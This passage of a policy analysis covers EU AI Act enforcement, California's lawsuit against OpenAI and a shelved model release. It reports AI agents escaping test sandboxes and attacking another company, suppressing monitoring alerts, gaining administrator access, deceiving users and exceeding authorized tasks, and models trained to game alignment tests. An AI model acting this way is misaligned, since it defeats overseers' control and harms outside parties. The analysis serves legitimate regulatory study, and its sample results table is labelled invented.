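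Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, agrees that testing falls outside the Act. He told Euronews that lawmakers had not foreseen agents that escape from tests, and that it was "a bit of a stretch" to say such an agent had entered service. An unnamed Commission official replied that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but could do so once a model escaped and affected the EU market. Hugging Face has customers in the EU. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) relays both views from Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

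The official's argument would awkwardly treat two equally careless developers differently. If both used the same flawed sandbox and only one developer's model happened to get out, the Act would apply only to that developer. In Polinsky and Shavell's terms, the Commission would be penalizing the spill instead of the substandard tank.

People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that it could instead treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment. This seems more promising, because OpenAI and Anthropic also sell models with systemic risk and must assess the risks of those. If the escaped agents ran on a version of a model already on sale, or close to it, the attack would be evidence about that model too. The Act also places some obligations on developers before release. According to the Commission, they must notify it once they know that they are developing one of the most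 advanced models.

A court may take years to decide whether the exemption applies, and until then the doubt lowers the expected penalty. If a developer thinks there is an even chance the exemption protects it, a fine for careless testing deters it half as much as the same fine for a careless release. The doubt also gives developers a reason to keep a risky model inside the company for longer, which is no safer if the model can get out.

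The European Commission called a special meeting of its scientific panel on October 9 to discuss incidents in which developers had lost control of models. According to Bot Mutiny, the experts worried that many such incidents go unreported. If the Act doesn't cover testing, a developer has no clear duty under it to report them.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16. He relied on laws much older than SB 53, so he did not have to show that OpenAI had released anything. The caption of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and its public nuisance law, which covers conditions that endanger a whole community.

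Bonta alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew that its models were dangerous and deliberately removed their safeguards while testing them in an environment they could escape. He alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs of escape for weeks and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it. He also alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies while assuring the public that it used secure sandboxes and robust monitoring. No court has ruled on these allegations.

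According to the complaint, OpenAI recently admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta accuses the company of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about. He says it answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit singled out OpenAI for a problem every major AI lab has identified. He said the company took misaligned behavior seriously and had engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office.

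Bonta is seeking civil penalties, an order that OpenAI change its practices, and the profits from the practices he considers dangerous. The unfair competition law allows up to $2,500 per violation, so the total depends almost entirely on what the court counts as a violation. If each of 80 losses of control were one violation, the maximum would be $200,000. If the court counted each of one million misled users, it would be $2.5 billion, which is more than a 3% fine on a company with $50 billion in revenue. A claim for profits resembles the fines that Bageri and colleagues recommend for cartels, but a court will have trouble determining how much OpenAI earned by testing a model in a weak sandbox.

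SB 53 seems the more natural law for a complaint about broken safety policies, but the caption does not mention it. One possible reason is that SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation. Another is its narrow wording. Developers must report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the Hugging Face attack apparently injured nobody. A separate clause covers models that deceive their developer to get around its monitoring, but only if the deception occurs outside tests designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A breach of SB 53 could still enter the case indirectly, because the unfair competition law lets a plaintiff base a claim on the violation of another law.

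The best-known accusation directly under SB 53 is still The Midas Project's February 2026 complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI rejected it, and it has apparently not led to a penalty.

Bonta's suit makes vague safety promises look riskier for companies than they do under SB 53 alone. A phrase like "robust monitoring" is hard to enforce as a commitment, so companies still have an incentive to write vaguely. But a court may find the phrase misleading if a company's internal records show it knew that its monitoring kept failing.

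The suit may also discourage candor. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off. A month later, it published research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. According to Boone, Bonta cites both disclosures in his complaint. Other developers' lawyers will have noticed the citations. This is a small, real example of the problem Arlen described.

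### A release that OpenAI cancelled

Delaying a release is one of the clearest forms of real safety effort, because it costs money and outsiders can see it. OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (Reuters, September 2026). Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorized.

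The news came on September 28, eight weeks after the AI Office gained the power to impose fines and five weeks after its first requests. The EU's fines could explain that timing, but several other explanations fit it equally well.

Suppose shelving the model cost OpenAI a one-month lead worth $500 million, half the gain from the two-month head start in the earlier example. With a maximum fine of $1.5 billion, fear of the fine would justify shelving the model only if releasing it raised the chance of paying the maximum by more than 33 percentage points. A developer that the AI Office was already questioning might have thought a fine unusually likely, and the failed tests would have made negligence easier to prove. An increase that large still seems too high for a regulator that had never fined anyone, although the Commission's power to keep a model off the market also put pressure on OpenAI.

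The dates alone make lawsuits a weaker explanation. The US Federal Trade Commission confirmed an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies on September 30, and Axios reported that it sent formal demands for documents on October 14. California sued a month after that. OpenAI could have expected legal trouble earlier, though, because its agents had attacked another company. A legal nonprofit has also sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law, and OpenAI says the case has no merit.

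Publicity had been building since July. A second embarrassing incident would have hurt OpenAI more than the first because legislators and business customers were already alarmed. Publicity may also have strengthened employees who wanted more caution, as in the workplaces Johnson studied. Bonta's complaint quotes current and former employees who warned of a "meaningful risk" that developers could soon lose control of AI irreversibly.

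Customer demand is probably the strongest alternative to the fine as an explanation for why OpenAI held the model back. Businesses pay for agents that do what they ask and nothing else, so a model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is a poor product as well as a dangerous one. OpenAI would have had a reason to hold it back under any law. That reason wouldn't apply to a model that works perfectly for its users but also helps a stranger grow a virus. A developer that shelved such a model would give up revenue to protect people who aren't its customers, which would be much better evidence that something other than the market was restraining it.

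OpenAI's own concern about safety may have been enough to make it shelve the model. The company had safety standards and staff whose job was to apply them, and Jain cited those standards in explaining the decision. Outsiders can't check this account, but shelving a nearly finished model is expensive, so OpenAI probably didn't do it just to make a good impression.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. If that model did much better on the alignment tests its predecessor had failed, and on tests that outsiders devised, the delay made it somewhat safer. If it improved only on the original tests, OpenAI may have trained it mainly to score well on them, which Kutasov and colleagues showed is possible.

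### Changes after the attack

OpenAI also wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that stricter requirements were slowing its releases. By then it faced every kind of pressure at once, so the date doesn't help identify the cause. The cancelled release supports the statement, but a better test would be to measure how long OpenAI now waits between finishing and releasing a model, and how often the requirements lead it to change or abandon one.

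Pusateri said that since the attack OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for identifying when agents act against the company's instructions or goals. The reports are documentation, though outsiders learned things from METR's investigation that they could not have learned otherwise. Stronger safeguards are real safety effort if they work. The framework could be documentation or safety effort, depending on whether anyone stops an experiment when it identifies a problem.

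OpenAI had a reason to make these changes that had nothing to do with penalties. Bonta alleges that swarms of OpenAI's agents had also attacked the company's own systems and gained administrator-level access to critical ones. That would make the company want a better sandbox to protect itself. Chemical companies likewise had their own reasons to prevent accidents at their plants.

Less is public about how Anthropic changed its testing. Anthropic disclosed its incidents within days of OpenAI's announcement, and the AI Office has asked it the same questions about what it changed.

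### How to tell what the fines did

The AI Act offered a better chance than the GDPR to separate the effect of fines from the effect of duties. Its duties for new general-purpose models began on August 2, 2025, and the power to fine began on August 2, 2026. Because the duties stayed the same, a researcher could have compared developers' conduct in the months before and after fines became possible.

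The Hugging Face attack came less than three weeks before that date and made the comparison largely unreliable, because any improvement since August might be a response to the attack. Developers also knew the date in advance and could have prepared for it, which would make the effect of the fines look smaller than it is.

One way to keep the comparison useful is to look at risks that the attack did not involve. The following invented results show what outsiders might have found by testing the same developers before and after August.

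| Test | Before August 2 | After August 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents escape from the sandbox | 6% of attempts | 2% of attempts | 4 points lower |
| Testers get past the filter for biological weapons | 6% of attempts | 5% of attempts | 1 point lower |

The fines cover both risks, but the attack concerned only the first. If everything else affected both risks equally, the attack would account for about three points of the improvement in sandboxes. The fines could account for at most one point, and ordinary technical progress might also explain that point. An equal improvement in both rows would be better evidence that the fines had an effect.

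Comparing companies that signed the Code of Practice with companies that did not cannot show the effect of fines, because both groups face the same 3% ceiling. It could show the effect of signing, or of closer supervision for those that stayed out. But companies chose whether to sign, so the groups may differ in other ways. Meta was the only leading American developer that Christoph named as a holdout, and one company's peculiarities could easily explain any difference. According to Borak, Meta's models were also involved in one of the summer's hacking incidents, so both groups had incidents.

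Comparing a developer's European releases with its releases elsewhere comes closer to isolating the effect of the fines. If the same model reached Europe with stronger safeguards, or only after more testing, the company's general concern for safety could not explain the difference. But EU privacy and competition law could, because they also delay products in Europe. And a developer that builds one safe version for the whole world would show no difference, even if the EU's fines were the only reason it did so.

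The Act gives older models until August 2027 to comply, so researchers can compare how a single company treats its newer and older models. A developer that fears fines should improve the safeguards on its newer models first and neglect the older ones until the deadline approaches. One that mainly fears bad publicity or losing customers should care about any model people still use. Developers retire old models quickly, so researchers don't have long to collect the data.

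All these comparisons need measurements checked by someone other than the developer. In November 2026 the think tanks The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain asked EU leaders for something similar in an open letter, which Uuk summarizes. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell joined them. They point out that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, including how much computing power a developer used and what its evaluations found. They also urge the Commission to follow its information requests with model evaluations and, where necessary, fines and removal from the market.

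The signatories already favor strict regulation, but the verification they request would be useful even to a researcher who expected fines to do nothing. The AI Office has the legal tools for it. The rules on how the office gains access to a model for testing have been in force since August 10, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission said in December that it had "only sent requests for information" in the cases of OpenAI and Anthropic.

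If California's suit goes ahead, OpenAI will probably have to hand over internal messages, as Volkswagen and Boeing did. Some of them may show why OpenAI's managers decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, and whether anyone mentioned a fine when they discussed it.
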